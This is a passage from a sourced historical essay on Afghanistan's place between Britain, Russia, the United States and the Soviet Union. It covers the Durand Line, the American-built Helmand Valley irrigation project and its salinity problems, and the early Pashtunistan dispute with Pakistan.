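# Afghanistan between the Superpowers: Rival Aid and the Soviet Invasion of 1979

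## Afghanistan before the aid contest

From the mid-1950s to the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union both paid to develop Afghanistan. They built roads, airports, dams and factories, and the Soviet Union also armed and trained the Afghan army. The Afghan government took money from both without allying with either. This arrangement broke down in April 1978, when Afghan communists seized power in a military coup, and in December 1979 the Soviet army invaded.

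Afghan rulers had dealt with rival empires in much the same way for about a century before the first American or Soviet engineer arrived. Geography largely determined their methods and the limits of those methods.

### A country without a coast

Afghanistan is about the size of France, and most of it is mountain or dry land. Perhaps 12 million people lived there in the middle of the twentieth century, though nobody had taken a reliable census. The Soviet Union lay to the north and Iran to the west. British India lay to the south and east until 1947, when Pakistan replaced it on that border.

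The nearest port for heavy cargo was Karachi. Goods went by rail from there to the frontier beyond Peshawar, then by road through the Khyber Pass to Kabul. A landlocked country needs a transit route like this, through a neighbour to the sea and foreign markets. Whoever governs the neighbour can close the route, which gives them leverage over the landlocked country. The British had used theirs openly. In August 1919, at the end of a short war, they stopped Afghan rulers from importing arms through India, and wrote in the peace terms that they did so "to mark their displeasure" (*Treaty of Peace between Governments of India and Afghanistan*, 1919, reproduced by Afghanpedia).

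British and Russian engineers had built railways up to the Afghan border for military reasons and stopped there. Abdur Rahman Khan, the amir (ruler) from 1880 to 1901, wanted no railways inside the country. He called it folly in his memoirs, quoted in *Reading the Economic History of Afghanistan* (Roy, 2020), to lay them across a country without the arms to resist a great power. The lack of railways also isolated Afghan towns from each other. A journey with pack animals between any two major towns took at least a month, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Afghanistan xi. Admin*. The government did not finish a motor road over the Hindu Kush, the range that cuts off the northern plains from Kabul, until 1933. A merchant on those plains was far closer to a Soviet railhead than to Karachi.

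### Buffer and client

In the nineteenth century Russia was expanding south through Central Asia while Britain expanded north-west through India. An Afghan ruler who leaned towards one of them risked an attack by the other. Dost Mohammad Khan, amir in the 1830s, wanted to recover Peshawar from the Sikhs. When the British would not help him, he turned to the Russians. British troops invaded before he had reached any agreement with Russia, according to Rouland's *Great Game to 9/11* (2014). They withdrew in 1842 after a humiliating war. A second British invasion, in 1878, led to a treaty in which a later amir gave Britain control of his foreign relations in return for an annual subsidy.

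Afghanistan had become a buffer state, a weaker country between two stronger rivals that each want to keep the other out. Its independence suited both the British and Russian empires well enough, since the likely alternative was the other's army on the frontier. By 1907 both governments had begun to worry about Germany, and they settled Afghanistan's status in a written agreement, without including any Afghans in the negotiations. Russia declared the country outside its sphere of influence, and Britain promised to use its influence there only peacefully.

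Diplomacy helped Afghanistan survive, partly because the country was very hard to hold and conquest did not seem worthwhile. The CIA's *Afghanistan's International Position* (1962) described earlier Afghan strategy as "limited to playing off its powerful and mutually antagonistic neighbors". In October 1919 Lord Chelmsford, the viceroy of India, advised London not to reimpose control over Afghan foreign policy, because any such treaty would be worthless as soon as British troops stopped enforcing it.

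The subsidy made Britain a patron, a strong state that supplies money, arms or protection, and Afghanistan its client, the weaker state that receives them. Abdur Rahman used British money and weapons to build a standing army of 50,000 to 60,000 men, which he needed because he faced seventeen major rebellions in fifteen years. By Rouland's account, he preached holy war against the British while he collected their subsidies. He could not have ruled as he did without the subsidies, and *The Cost of Support to Afghanistan* (Clark, 2020) traces Afghanistan's beginnings as a rentier state, one that lives largely on income from abroad and not on taxing its own people, to this money.

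### The Durand Line

On 12 November 1893 Abdur Rahman, whose patron was Britain, agreed with Sir Henry Mortimer Durand, the foreign secretary of British India, on a line dividing Afghanistan from British India. The line ran through the lands of the Pashtuns, whom the British called Pathans. The Pashtuns were the dominant people of Afghanistan and included the royal family. The British got the limit on Afghan authority that they wanted, but they also split the tribal lands and created a lasting source of tension, as Woldman (1974) told the US State Department in *Pakistan Afghanistan The Durand Line and Pathan Issue*.

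If the British cut the frontier tribes out of his dominions, Abdur Rahman warned the viceroy, "you will always be engaged in fighting and troubles with them." He accepted the Durand Line anyway because he wanted no war with Britain and needed British support to keep his throne.

The meaning of the 1893 agreement is still disputed. The historian Amin Saikal, whom Rouland cites, holds that Abdur Rahman took the line to mark which government was responsible for which tribes, and never regarded it as a permanent border. The CIA analysts described the agreement as a formal acceptance of the border, and their view is supported by the fact that Abdur Rahman's grandson agreed to uphold the line in 1919 in return for full independence. The written agreements seem to favor the CIA analysts' reading, but Afghan governments never stopped cultivating the tribes on the far side.

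### The ruling family

Amanullah Khan, the grandson of Abdur Rahman Khan, took the throne in 1919, declared independence and fought a brief war that led Britain to accept it. He then tried to remake the country quickly, with new taxes, universal conscription, schools for girls and changes to marriage law. Tribal revolts drove him out in January 1929. By the end of that year the national army no longer existed and the treasury was empty.

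Nadir Khan, a former minister of war, won the throne in October 1929 with the help of his brothers and reigned as Nadir Shah. He cancelled almost all of Amanullah's reforms. An assassin killed him in 1933, and his son Mohammad Zahir Shah became king at nineteen. Zahir Shah reigned for forty years, but his uncles governed in his name for the first twenty. Hashim Khan was prime minister until 1946, followed by Shah Mahmud Khan until 1953.

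Two of the king's cousins, the brothers Mohammad Daoud and Mohammad Naim, belonged to the next generation. Daoud, a general, commanded the army corps in Kabul during the 1940s. He was prime minister from 1953 to 1963, with Naim as his foreign minister. In 1973 he overthrew the king and made himself president, and he held that office until the communists killed him in 1978. He shaped the policy of taking aid from both superpowers more than anyone else did.

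### Neutrality, and the treaty of 1931

After Britain gave up its control in 1919, Afghan rulers could deal directly with their northern neighbour, Soviet Russia. It was the first state to recognise Amanullah's government, and it later supplied aircraft and pilots. By the end of the 1920s, eighteen of the Afghan air force's twenty-five pilots were Russians. But when Amanullah sent troops to help Muslim rebels in Soviet Central Asia, the Soviet government demanded that he withdraw them, and he agreed in November 1922.

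In June 1931 Nadir Shah signed a Treaty of Mutual Neutrality and Non-Aggression with the Soviet Union, which replaced a pact of 1926. In the earlier pact, printed in the Qatar Digital Library's *Revision of Aitchison's Treaties*, the two states had already renounced armed interference in each other's internal affairs. The Afghan foreign minister had also pledged that his government would sign nothing contrary to that pact while it lasted, as recorded in the Qatar Digital Library's *A collection of treaties, engagements and sanads relating to India*. The 1931 treaty also obliged each state to prevent activities on its soil that might do the other "political or military injury". The Soviet government had therefore promised in writing to keep the Red Army out of Afghanistan, in return for a promise that nobody would use the country as a base against it.

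The treaty was still in force after the Second World War, and in Rouland's view closer ties with the United States would have broken it by amounting to an alliance with a third party. That is a strict reading, and Nadir Shah does not seem to have shared it, although he had promised neutrality to one neighbour. An India Office file of 1931 to 1935, in the Qatar Digital Library's *Afghanistan*, concerns a £75,000 grant from his other neighbour, British India, which his government spent on arms.

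The same caution kept the country out of both world wars. In 1915 a Turkish and German mission came to Kabul to plan an invasion of India. Habibullah Khan, Amanullah's father, gave the mission vague encouragement but stayed neutral. In the second war many of the Afghan elite sympathised with Germany, but they had seen Iran's friendship with Germany end in occupation by Soviet and British troops, and they kept Afghanistan neutral again.

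Hashim Khan's foreign policy in these years formed the basis for what Afghans called *bi-tarafi*, literally "without sides". It is usually called nonalignment in English, which in the Cold War meant dealing with both blocs but joining neither. The historian Robert Rakove, interviewed for CISAC's *New book unveils untold story of U.S. engagement in Afghanistan*, describes the Afghan leaders of the Cold War as heirs to this tradition. Afghanistan had practised it for decades before other new states adopted it.

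While Afghanistan stayed out of alliances, Hashim Khan looked for rich, distant partners and brought in German, Japanese and Italian firms. Afghan governments most wanted the United States as a partner, since it had money and technical skill, had no colonies nearby and was unlikely to invade from so far away. Allahdad (2025), in *Afghan-American Relations in the Pre-Cold War Era*, describes their approaches in 1921, 1925 and 1931, each of which American officials politely put off. In 1921 the secretary of state saw little prospect of trade apart from sapphires and lapis lazuli. The United States recognised the Afghan government in 1934 and opened a legation, a mission one rank below an embassy, in June 1942, when the war had made the region important.

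### How the state paid its way

The government in Kabul was poor even by the standards of its neighbours. Until reforms began in the late nineteenth century, it mostly left tax collection to tribal and village elders, who kept a substantial profit. Giustozzi (2008), in *Afghanistan transition without end*, likens this system to tax farming. The government introduced an income tax only in 1944. It relied instead on indirect taxes, chiefly duties on imports and exports, because officials could collect them at a customs post without assessing anyone's land or income.

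*Some Aspects of the Afghan Tax System* (Kazemi, 1970) gives figures from the late 1950s onwards. In 1958 all taxes came to about 4 per cent of national product, compared with 7 per cent in Pakistan and 10 per cent in India a year or so later. Direct taxes on income, land and livestock made up about a quarter of Afghan tax revenue. Their share was falling, so it may have been somewhat larger in the 1940s, though total revenue would still have been very small.

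Poverty explains only part of this. Amanullah had lost his throne after introducing new taxes and conscription. The family that followed him avoided heavy taxation because taxing the Pashtun valleys was riskier for a king than borrowing abroad. It sought loans and assistance from the Soviet Union, Britain, Germany and Japan.

Afghanistan's main export was karakul, the curly pelts of newborn lambs, which furriers made into coats and hats. During the Second World War, the American minister in Kabul, Cornelius Engert, helped keep the pelts moving to the United States. Wartime shortages had cut off imports, leaving Afghans few foreign goods to buy, so the government built up a reserve of dollars. Private business had also grown, around a single bank, Bank-e Melli. Its president, Abdul Majid Zabuli, ran it with government backing and a set of trading monopolies. Between 1933 and 1946 the bank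 invested in fifty trading and manufacturing firms, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Economy xi. In Modern Afghanistan*.

During the Second World War, deliveries of machinery stopped, prices rose steeply and the government abandoned half-built projects. This convinced the younger members of the elite, including Daoud, that the country had to modernise faster. They also wanted a better army, mainly for use at home, because tribesmen had already overthrown one king and were still armed. Towards the end of the war, Daoud asked the United States for a training mission, but American officials refused on the ground that Afghanistan had stayed neutral and was therefore not an ally. Britain began to equip and train the Afghan forces after the war, and by 1947 the army and air force depended on British supplies.

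### The British leave

In August 1947 Britain left India and divided it into two states, India and Pakistan. The CIA analysts thought that this had "fundamentally" changed Afghanistan's international position. For a century British power in India had balanced Russian power to the north, and now it was gone. The Soviet Union had come out of the war stronger than ever. As early as 1943 Engert had reported from Kabul that Afghans expected it to demand land from its neighbours and did not expect Britain or the United States to be able to stop it.

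Pakistan took over the British side of the frontier but lacked Britain's strength and could not hold off the Soviet Union on Afghanistan's behalf. It did control Karachi, the railway and the Khyber Pass, so it inherited Britain's full leverage over Afghan trade. Good relations with Pakistan would have been the obvious precaution. The Afghan envoy in Washington said much the same to an American diplomat in December 1948, according to the diplomat's note (Leach, 1948, *Memorandum of Conversation*). But he made cooperation conditional on a settlement for the six million Pashtuns east of the Durand Line. His government was demanding that they have a state or special status of their own, Pashtunistan.

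The United States was the only remaining power rich enough to take Britain's place. It had no army in the region and had shown little interest in acquiring a client there. But American engineers were for hire, and the Afghan government could pay them with dollars earned from karakul exports. In 1946 the government began spending those dollars on an American construction company and a plan to irrigate the Helmand River valley.

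## The Helmand Valley project, 1946-1979

The Helmand River rises in the Hindu Kush near Kabul and runs south-west for about 800 miles to marshes on the Iranian border. It carries about 40 per cent of Afghanistan's water and crosses a plain that gets two or three inches of rain a year. Farmers had irrigated parts of the plain for more than two thousand years, and from 1910 the Afghan government tried to restore the old canals. Japanese engineers dug nine miles of a new canal, the Boghra, between 1937 and 1941. During the war, according to Rouland, an Afghan engineer trained at Cornell extended it to twenty-five miles.

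In 1946 the Afghan government had about $20 million in reserve and set aside $17 million of it for the valleys of the Helmand and its main tributary, the Arghandab. It hired Morrison-Knudsen, a construction company from Boise, Idaho, that had built the Hoover Dam. International Engineering Company's *Final design report on Kajakai Dam, Arghandab Dam, and Boghra Canal Projects* (1956) dates the contract to 14 March 1946. The United States government neither signed the contract nor paid for it.

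Afghan ministers wanted to grow food and fibre that the country was importing, to earn foreign exchange from the surplus, and to settle nomads on the new land. Shah Mahmud, the prime minister, wrote in 1946 that American interest meant Afghanistan was free of great-power threats "for the first time in our history". He proposed to cut the army to an internal security force and spend the savings on development.

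### Building without surveys

Morrison-Knudsen began by repairing old canals. Halfway through, it told the government that the canals would need a storage dam and reservoir to be of much use, which made the project far bigger than the ministers had budgeted for. The company also suggested surveys to find out whether the river held enough water. The ministers replied that an estimate accurate to within 20 per cent would do, according to *The Helmand Valley Project in Afghanistan* (Clapp-Wincek and Baldwin, 1983), an evaluation for the US Agency for International Development (USAID). The company accepted that and went ahead.

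Historians are more critical of Morrison-Knudsen. Cullather (2002), in *Damming Afghanistan*, writes that the company would normally have studied soils and drainage at length, but that it and the government convinced themselves they could skip these studies. Robert Rakove, in his interview with CISAC, argues that the company promised too much and misled the Afghans. Morrison-Knudsen had little reason to insist on surveys, since the government was paying it to build and the company would lose nothing if the crops failed.

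By September 1949, about $20 million had been spent. The American ambassador, Louis Dreyfus, cabled that the Afghans had received "one short road, one diversion dam, and one incomplete canal". *In Afghanistan, the rise and fall of ‘Little America’*, by the journalist Rajiv Chandrasekaran and published by Almendron, recounts that the company admitted to the State Department that month that there should have been more to show for the money. The company now estimated the full cost at $63 million, and the Afghan treasury was nearly empty.

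### The Export-Import Bank loans

In February 1949 an Afghan government mission asked the Export-Import Bank for $55 million. The bank is a United States agency that lends foreign buyers money to buy American goods and services. Abdul Majid Zabuli, the banker, who was by then minister of national economy, presented the request as a single plan in which farms, power and factories depended on each other. The bank doubted that his government could manage so much and agreed to finance only the river works. The Afghans objected that irrigation alone would not earn enough in time to repay the debt.

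Published accounts disagree about how much the bank lent. A State Department note attached to Leach's record of a conversation in December 1949 shows that the Afghans applied formally for the first loan on 15 August and that the bank approved $21 million on 23 November. The second loan was for $18.5 million. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Kajakay Dam* rounds it to $18 million and dates it to November 1953, while Rouland writes that the Afghan ambassador signed the papers in May 1954. The bank probably approved the loan in November and completed it in May. The two loans totalled $39.5 million, at 3.5 per cent interest.

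The higher figure of $55 million comes from mistaking the amount requested for the amount lent, as Kurlander does. Cullather puts the first loan at $12 million in 1950, which would lower the total to about $30 million, but this contradicts the official record. Both loans were credits, which the borrower must repay, rather than grants.

The smaller loan also harmed the engineering. Morrison-Knudsen saved money by cutting ground-water surveys, among other things. Cullather reports that the Afghan application had included a sum for soil surveys, which the bank refused as an unnecessary expense. The Afghan government had earlier declined to pay for surveys, so the bank was repeating a mistake that the government was now trying to correct.

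### Two dams and an authority

Morrison-Knudsen built the Arghandab dam, north of Kandahar, between June 1950 and January 1952, and finished the larger Kajakai dam on the Helmand in April 1953. Kajakai is an earth and rock dam across a limestone gorge, about 98 metres high in the original design. Its reservoir could hold 2.35 cubic kilometres of water, nearly five times as much as the Arghandab's. The two dams cost about $12.8 million and $6.7 million. Downstream, a low dam diverted water into the Boghra canal and its branches, which the designers expected to serve about 109,000 acres (44,000 hectares).

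The engineers designed the dams with great care, drilling rock cores, hiring a geologist to examine the gorge and allowing for earthquakes. International Engineering Company did this work for Morrison-Knudsen. Its design report lists irrigation studies among the preliminary studies, but no soil survey of the land to be farmed. The river was also poorly known. The US Geological Survey dates its project to measure the Helmand's flow from 1952, the year Morrison-Knudsen completed the first dam.

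In the same year, at the Export-Import Bank's urging, the government set up the Helmand Valley Authority to run the whole project. The model was the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that had dammed the Tennessee River in the 1930s and transformed a poor part of the American South. President Truman was devoted to the idea and wanted similar authorities on the Yangtze and the Danube. The Afghan version took 1,800 square miles out of local control. It gradually took on schools, clinics, housing and industry as well as water, and in the 1950s and early 1960s it accounted for up to a fifth of central government spending.

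Cullather explains this enthusiasm by arguing that a dam promised both governments political results without a political fight. It gave Kabul a reason to count, tax and move people whom the state had hardly touched. It gave Washington an answer to communist land reform, since engineers could create new farmland and none had to be taken from the rich. The project also fitted the theory of modernisation then spreading through American universities, which held that investment, a class of small farmers and stable government would develop together. His account explains well why officials found the project so attractive, but less well why the Afghan government had started digging decades before any American theorist took an interest. Food imports and a shortage of foreign exchange seem enough to explain that.

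### How irrigation spoiled the soil

In a wet climate, rain washes salt out of the ground, but in a desert the salt stays, and river water brings a little more. When a farmer floods a field, the crop uses only part of the water and the rest sinks. If it cannot drain away underground or through ditches, it accumulates and raises the water table (the level below which the ground is saturated) a little with every season's irrigation. Eventually the water table reaches the crop's roots, which is called waterlogging. Fine pores in the soil also draw water up to the surface, where it evaporates and leaves its salt behind as a white crust. Drains prevent both problems by holding the water table down, so that surplus water can wash the salt out of the field.

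In 1949, when the works were only half finished, the water table at the Boghra diversion dam rose to within a few inches of the surface, and salt appeared on the ground nearby. Cullather judges that the engineers could no longer justify the project from then on. But abandoning it would have humiliated both the monarchy and the company, and Truman made technical aid to poor countries part of American policy that same year.

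Soil surveys would have mattered most at Nad-i-Ali and Marja, two tracts of desert that the Boghra system was to turn into farmland. Both lay over a layer of conglomerate, a naturally cemented gravel that water could not pass through. Enough test pits would have revealed it before the canals arrived. Deep drains could have dealt with the problem afterwards, but they would have taken a tenth of the reclaimed land out of cultivation.

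The main canal made drainage harder everywhere. The builders had pieced it together from existing sections that ran too low on the slope. A higher canal would have let water run down across the fields and collect in drains at the bottom. The fields were also uneven, so farmers flooded the low spots when they tried to water the high ones. They paid nothing for water because officials would not challenge the religious principle that water from the sky is free. With water available all year, they also left their land fallow less often.

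Clapp-Wincek and Baldwin attribute much of the damage to farmers who did not know how to manage so much water. That seems unfair to the farmers, who had coped well with scarce water before the dams and whom nobody had prepared for more. The Pashto word for a dam meant an earth bank a few feet high, and engineers released the first water in the 1950s without giving the farmers notice. The Americans thought Afghan officials should inform them, and the Afghan officials said that farmers understood irrigation.

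### Settling the nomads

The government originally planned to settle 18,000 to 20,000 families on farms of fifteen acres, but over two decades it settled about 5,500. Administration was an obstacle from the start. In the early 1950s, settlers worked only 600 of the project's 4,300 cultivated hectares, while 15,000 applications for land lay unprocessed. Tenants of the government, its contractors and Morrison-Knudsen farmed most of the reclaimed land.

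Many nomads were wealthy in livestock and looked down on farmers, but officials assumed that they were poor and would gladly take up farming. The government had strong political reasons to want them settled. Most were Pashtuns, like the ruling family, and they moved back and forth across the Durand Line with little regard for taxes or customs posts. American advisers supported settling them partly because these migrations caused trouble with Pakistan.

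The first settlers, mainly nomads, came to Nad-i-Ali in 1951, and Marja followed a few years later. They had the least experience of farming and got some of the worst land, because established farmers already held the best. Rouland writes that the settlers had abandoned the new villages around Nad-i-Ali by 1960, but a survey team found farmers at work there in 1963, so either some settlers had stayed or others had soon replaced them. The average farm in Nad-i-Ali cleared 1,316 afghanis that year, about $20. Roughly half the farmers there and in Marja also had paid jobs, many of them building roads and drains for the Helmand Valley Authority, so these families depended largely on wages from the project.

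The authority later required applicants to have farmed before. By 1973, just under half of the settlers had farming experience, and about a third had been nomads. From 1974, new arrivals received about two hectares of land, while earlier settlers had received two or three times as much. The authority had settled related families together in the 1950s and 1960s, but it now mixed ethnic groups, which left the newcomers with little influence in disputes with officials or older villages.

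### A private contract becomes a test of prestige

Few Afghans distinguished the company's engineers from representatives of the American government. In his cable of September 1949, Dreyfus warned that criticism of Morrison-Knudsen was "seriously undermining" American prestige, and he recommended the first loan for that reason. According to Chandrasekaran, officials in Washington doubted that the project was sound but feared that the Soviet Union would rescue it if they did not. When the loan came through, the Afghan chargé d'affaires went to the State Department to give thanks. Leach recorded him as saying that it would reinforce his government's desire "to align itself with the Western democracies". The statement was surprising from the envoy of a government that prided itself on neutrality, and he may have been trying to please a lender.

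The loan tied American prestige more closely to the project. In October 1952 the secretary of state, Acheson (1952), told his diplomats in Kabul to cite the benefits of the first loan and express sympathy for a second. In 1953 another official predicted that failure for any reason would be "a severe blow to American prestige". According to a record published by the U.S. State Department, the treasury secretary, George Humphrey, complained at a National Security Council meeting in Eisenhower's first term that after all this work hardly anyone was using the dam. Eisenhower asked whether nomads might settle on the irrigated land. Harold Stassen, who ran foreign aid, answered that the dam was the Export-Import Bank's project, not his, but that his advisers were trying to put things right.

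By then the Americans had their own town on the river, where the children played tennis and went to a co-educational school (Aspen Public Radio, 2012). RFE/RL's *The Decline of Helmand's Industrial Powerhouse* reports that the company's factory in Chah-e Anjir employed more than 15,000 people at its height. When Daoud visited Washington in June 1958, the Helmand Valley was first on the list of economic problems he raised, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, June 25, 1958* (1958).

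Afghan members of parliament also demanded an investigation and wanted four ministers brought to court for questioning. The American aid agency commissioned a review of Morrison-Knudsen's work that was meant to be independent, but it gave the job to Tudor Engineering, one of the company's subsidiaries. Tudor's 1956 report forecast that the new farmland would raise national income. In 1959 the Afghan government ended Morrison-Knudsen's contract, and the two parted blaming each other. Engineers from the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal dam-building agency, took over the advisory work. The new minister of agriculture told the American ambassador that the United States was concentrating too much of its aid on one project. The ambassador agreed that new projects elsewhere would do more good, but he did not propose to give up this one.

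The Afghan government had some leverage over the United States, because a visible failure would embarrass them both. The Americans had much less leverage over the Afghans. For years they urged the authority to charge for water, which would have discouraged waste and paid for maintenance. Afghan officials refused, but the United States kept funding the project. Rakove argues that Washington's efforts to bail out the firm also led Stalin to suspect a grand American design in Afghanistan.

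### Bulldozers, then spades

In 1967 USAID and the Afghan government imported 170 tons of a new dwarf wheat, which ripened in half the time of the local kind and yielded about twice as much grain for each pound of seed. Flocks of migrating birds ate the first year's crop, which ripened just as they were passing over. After that the wheat spread quickly, along with fertiliser. But the new methods worked best on large, flat fields, and American advisers also wanted to level the land to stop the overwatering. They proposed to move the farmers out, bulldoze whole districts and hand back plots of equal value.

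The governor of Helmand province, who was also president of the valley authority, was responsible for carrying this out. Governors traditionally bought the post with bribes and recovered the money from the people they governed, so farmers did not trust the governor to return their land, and they met the bulldozers with rifles. The head of USAID visited in 1973 to press the governor to meet the authority's obligations but did not succeed, and American participation lapsed.

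American work in the valley resumed after Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, came to Kabul in 1974. Daoud, by then president, told him that the valley was an "unfinished symphony". American aid specialists in Kabul and Washington opposed going back, but their superiors overruled them. The new project was drainage, a cheap remedy that had been available thirty years earlier. Labourers dug the small farm drains by hand, and some went home and dug drains in their own fields. Land that salt had put out of production recovered to 75 per cent of its best output within a year, and net incomes on drained farms doubled or tripled. The work had reached several thousand of the 15,000 hectares in the worst-affected districts when the last Americans left in August 1979.

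### What the valley gained

Clapp-Wincek and Baldwin wrote their evaluation in Washington because the Soviet war made field work impossible. They relied on retired USAID files, interviews with people who had worked in the valley, and surveys of farmers, mainly those of 1963, 1970 and 1975. These surveys are the best evidence of how farm incomes changed. The figures here show the average farm's yearly net income in afghanis.

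| District | 1963 | 1970 | 1975 | Farmers reporting drainage and salt problems, 1970 | The same, 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nad-i-Ali (new land) | 1,316 | 30,763 | 27,223 | 20% | 48% |
| Marja (new land) | 4,708 | 31,020 | 26,209 | 33% | 60% |
| Shamalan (old farmland) | 7,803 | 37,170 | 54,959 | 11% | 37% |
| Darweshan (old farmland) | 8,203 | 29,711 | 70,509 | not given | not given |

The figures overstate the increases. They are not adjusted for inflation, the 1963 survey deducted costs that farmers did not pay, and cash income understates how well families lived in years when they ate most of what they grew. Some of the later rise came from cotton, whose world price tripled in the early 1970s. American rules forbade USAID to encourage cotton growing abroad, so British advisers helped the farmers with it. Even so, incomes clearly rose, partly because a steady water supply let farmers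 use the new seed and grow two crops a year in the same field.

The established farmers of Shamalan and Darweshan gained most, while incomes on the reclaimed desert were falling by 1975. On a slightly different measure, settlers on the reclaimed land earned less that year than farmers in Nowzad and Musa Qala, foothill districts that the big canals did not reach and that used their own traditional water systems. Farms in the settler districts of Nad-i-Ali and Marja cleared 31,346 and 26,516 afghanis, compared with 34,738 in Nowzad and 40,315 in Musa Qala.

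Cullather gives a darker account, citing a 1965 study that found lower yields per acre than before the dams. He also says that wheat yields in the early 1970s were among the lowest in the world. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the 1965 study came before the new wheat and fertiliser, and a drought emptied the Arghandab reservoir in 1971. The farm surveys show yields rising strongly in the 1960s and stalling by 1975 as the soil deteriorated.

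The cultivated area grew from 77,000 to about 145,000 hectares. According to the evaluation, the project cost $136.5 million. That is about $2,000 for each additional hectare. USAID and its predecessors provided $72 million, bank loans $39.5 million, and the Afghan government $25 million directly. Since Kabul had to repay the loans, its share was nearly half. Rouland gives a higher figure for Afghan spending, $95 million by the mid-1950s, including the loans. The valley received about half of all the money invested in Afghan agriculture and supplied 4 per cent of the country's wheat in 1975. It produced 19 per cent of the cotton but earned little foreign exchange, although earning it had been one of the main reasons for starting the project. The economist Nake Kamrany, whom Rouland cites, counted seven major objectives and judged that the project had achieved only flood protection, at a very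 high cost.

Clapp-Wincek and Baldwin nevertheless concluded that the project was not a total failure, and thought that farmers in the valley probably had the highest incomes of any farming region in the country. By 1962 health workers had brought malaria, smallpox and typhoid under control there. American money later built a hospital and more than twenty schools, though only about 4,000 children attended the schools. When Chandrasekaran talked to people in Helmand decades later, he found that they remembered the Americans' project with "genuine fondness", as he said at the event recorded in the Wilson Center's *The Legacy of Little America*. They knew that Americans had built the canals that still watered their farms, and that everything after the Americans left had been bad. But war had made the 1960s and 1970s look better than they were, and the people who remembered those years were those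 who had stayed, not the settlers who had given up and left.

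## The Pashtunistan dispute and the first border closure, 1947-1955

Much of the material for the Helmand works came through Pakistan, and from 1947 the Afghan government was in open dispute with Pakistan over the Pashtuns east of the Durand Line. Pakistan held up Afghan trade in 1950 and again in 1955. Each time, the Afghan government turned to the Soviet Union for another trade route.

### What the Afghan government wanted

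During the Second World War, Afghan ministers asked Britain to give back the frontier lands, or to make them autonomous, if India became independent. Britain refused, according to Longeteig's *Afghanistan-Pakistan* (1978), a study for the US State Department. On 3 June 1947 the British announced the partition of India. Within ten days, Woldman writes, the Afghan government told Britain that the people between the Durand Line and the river Indus were Afghans, who must be free to choose independence or to join Afghanistan, Pakistan or India. The British replied that Afghanistan had confirmed the line by treaty in 1921.

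The Afghan government never settled on boundaries for Pashtunistan. The usual version included the North-West Frontier Province, the tribal territory between it and the border, and Baluchistan, a desert province to the south with a coast on the Arabian Sea. A United Nations briefing paper, *The Afghan-Pakistan Dispute over "Pakhtunistan"* (1956), put the total area at about 170,000 square miles, more than half of West Pakistan, and the population at some seven million. Baluchistan made up over three-quarters of the land but had only about a million inhabitants, many of whom were not Pashtuns.

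Afghan officials also disagreed about what status the territory should have. In February 1950 the Afghan chief of staff said of the province around Karachi, "Sind is our border and we must have it." Two years later the Afghan ambassador to the United Nations, Mohammad Kabir Ludin, proposed a federation of Afghanistan, Pashtunistan and Pakistan. According to American records cited in *The Great Game Anew* (Leake, 2013), he admitted that Pakistan would gain nothing from it except an end to the dispute. In 1955 *Time* magazine reported that Daoud was demanding everything west of the Indus, down to the sea. But that June his brother Naim told the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that Afghanistan did not want an inch of Pakistan. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, San Francisco, June 24, 1955* (1955), Naim would have been satisfied with a promise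 that Pakistan's Pashtuns could vote on their future, perhaps in ten years.

Afghanistan seems to have varied the size of its demand depending on the audience. But in every version, the new state would be formed from Pakistan's territory, and Afghanistan's own Pashtuns would get no vote.

Afghan rulers had practical reasons to keep pressing for Pashtunistan. Tribesmen from the British side of the Durand Line had helped put the royal family on the throne in 1929 and could remove it. Before 1947 Afghan rulers had also encouraged unrest among those tribes to deter another British invasion, a policy known as the "prickly hedge". A friendly Pashtun state with a coast would have ended Afghanistan's dependence on Karachi. Daoud also had personal reasons, since he had campaigned for Pashtunistan from the start and his standing with the tribes depended on it.

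### The two cases

The Afghan case rested on history and on how Britain had governed the frontier. Afghan rulers had held Peshawar and the country around it from 1747 to 1834, and the royal family descended from Peshawar's last Afghan governor. Afghanistan argued that Britain had forced the Durand Line on a weak ruler. It also argued that Britain had treated the tribal territory as a protectorate outside British India proper, and so had no title there to pass on to Pakistan. In a letter accompanying the 1921 treaty, Britain had acknowledged that the Afghan government had an interest in the condition of the frontier tribes.

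Pakistan answered that it had inherited Britain's rights and that Afghan governments had accepted the line in 1905, 1919 and 1921. It also argued that the people concerned had chosen Pakistan. In July 1947 the British held a referendum in the settled districts of the frontier province, and 99 per cent of those who voted chose Pakistan over India. In the tribal territory, Pakistani officials held councils within three months of independence, and the tribal leaders signed declarations that began "We are part of Pakistan." When the Afghan parliament repudiated the British treaties on 26 July 1949, Pakistan replied that empires had also imposed Afghanistan's borders with Iran and the Soviet Union, so the same argument would put those borders in doubt.

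Pakistan had the stronger legal case, and American officials privately thought so, although the United States did not publicly endorse the Durand Line until March 1956. Afghanistan's case was strongest on the tribal territory, because Britain held in 1947 that its authority there would lapse. But that left the decision to the tribes, whose leaders signed agreements with Pakistan, which had promised to continue the British subsidies. The Afghan government obtained no pledges from the chiefs it invited to Kabul. Leake quotes American intelligence officers who could not find a single tribe that had committed itself as a whole to Pashtunistan.

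The referendum is weaker evidence. Voters could choose only India or Pakistan, and the main Pashtun nationalist movement, Abdul Ghaffar Khan's Red Shirts, boycotted it for that reason. Longeteig notes that 51 per cent of those eligible voted, compared with 60 per cent in a provincial election the year before, and considers the boycott's effect trifling. The figures suggest that few people stayed away because of the boycott, but they do not indicate how Pashtuns would have voted if independence had been on the ballot.

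Pakistan's leaders had reasons to refuse that had little to do with treaties. The country was new, and India lay between its two halves. It had fought India over Kashmir, and its army had 140,000 men against India's 410,000. It also faced separatists in East Bengal. A 1957 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute called the loss of everything west of the Indus "a prelude to national extinction". Successive governments therefore denied there was anything to discuss. This infuriated the Afghans, particularly because Pakistan claimed a say in the fate of its own kinsmen in Kashmir.

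### The fuel stoppage and the 1950 agreement

The quarrel became violent within two years. In 1948 Pakistan arrested Ghaffar Khan, and its troops killed more than forty of his followers at a protest. In 1949 Pakistani aircraft bombed a village on the Afghan side of the line, killing 23 people. They were hunting the Faqir of Ipi, a tribal leader who had fought the British and was probably paid by Afghanistan.

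In January 1950 Pakistan stopped petrol and diesel from crossing the border, saying that Afghan lorry drivers were breaking safety rules. The Library of Congress' *The Pashtunistan Issue* puts the stoppage at about three months and presumes that Pakistan was retaliating for tribral raids. But the best-documented raid, which Pakistan said involved about 500 Afghan tribesmen and soldiers, came only at the end of September, so Pakistan was more likely responding to the skirmishes and propaganda of 1949.

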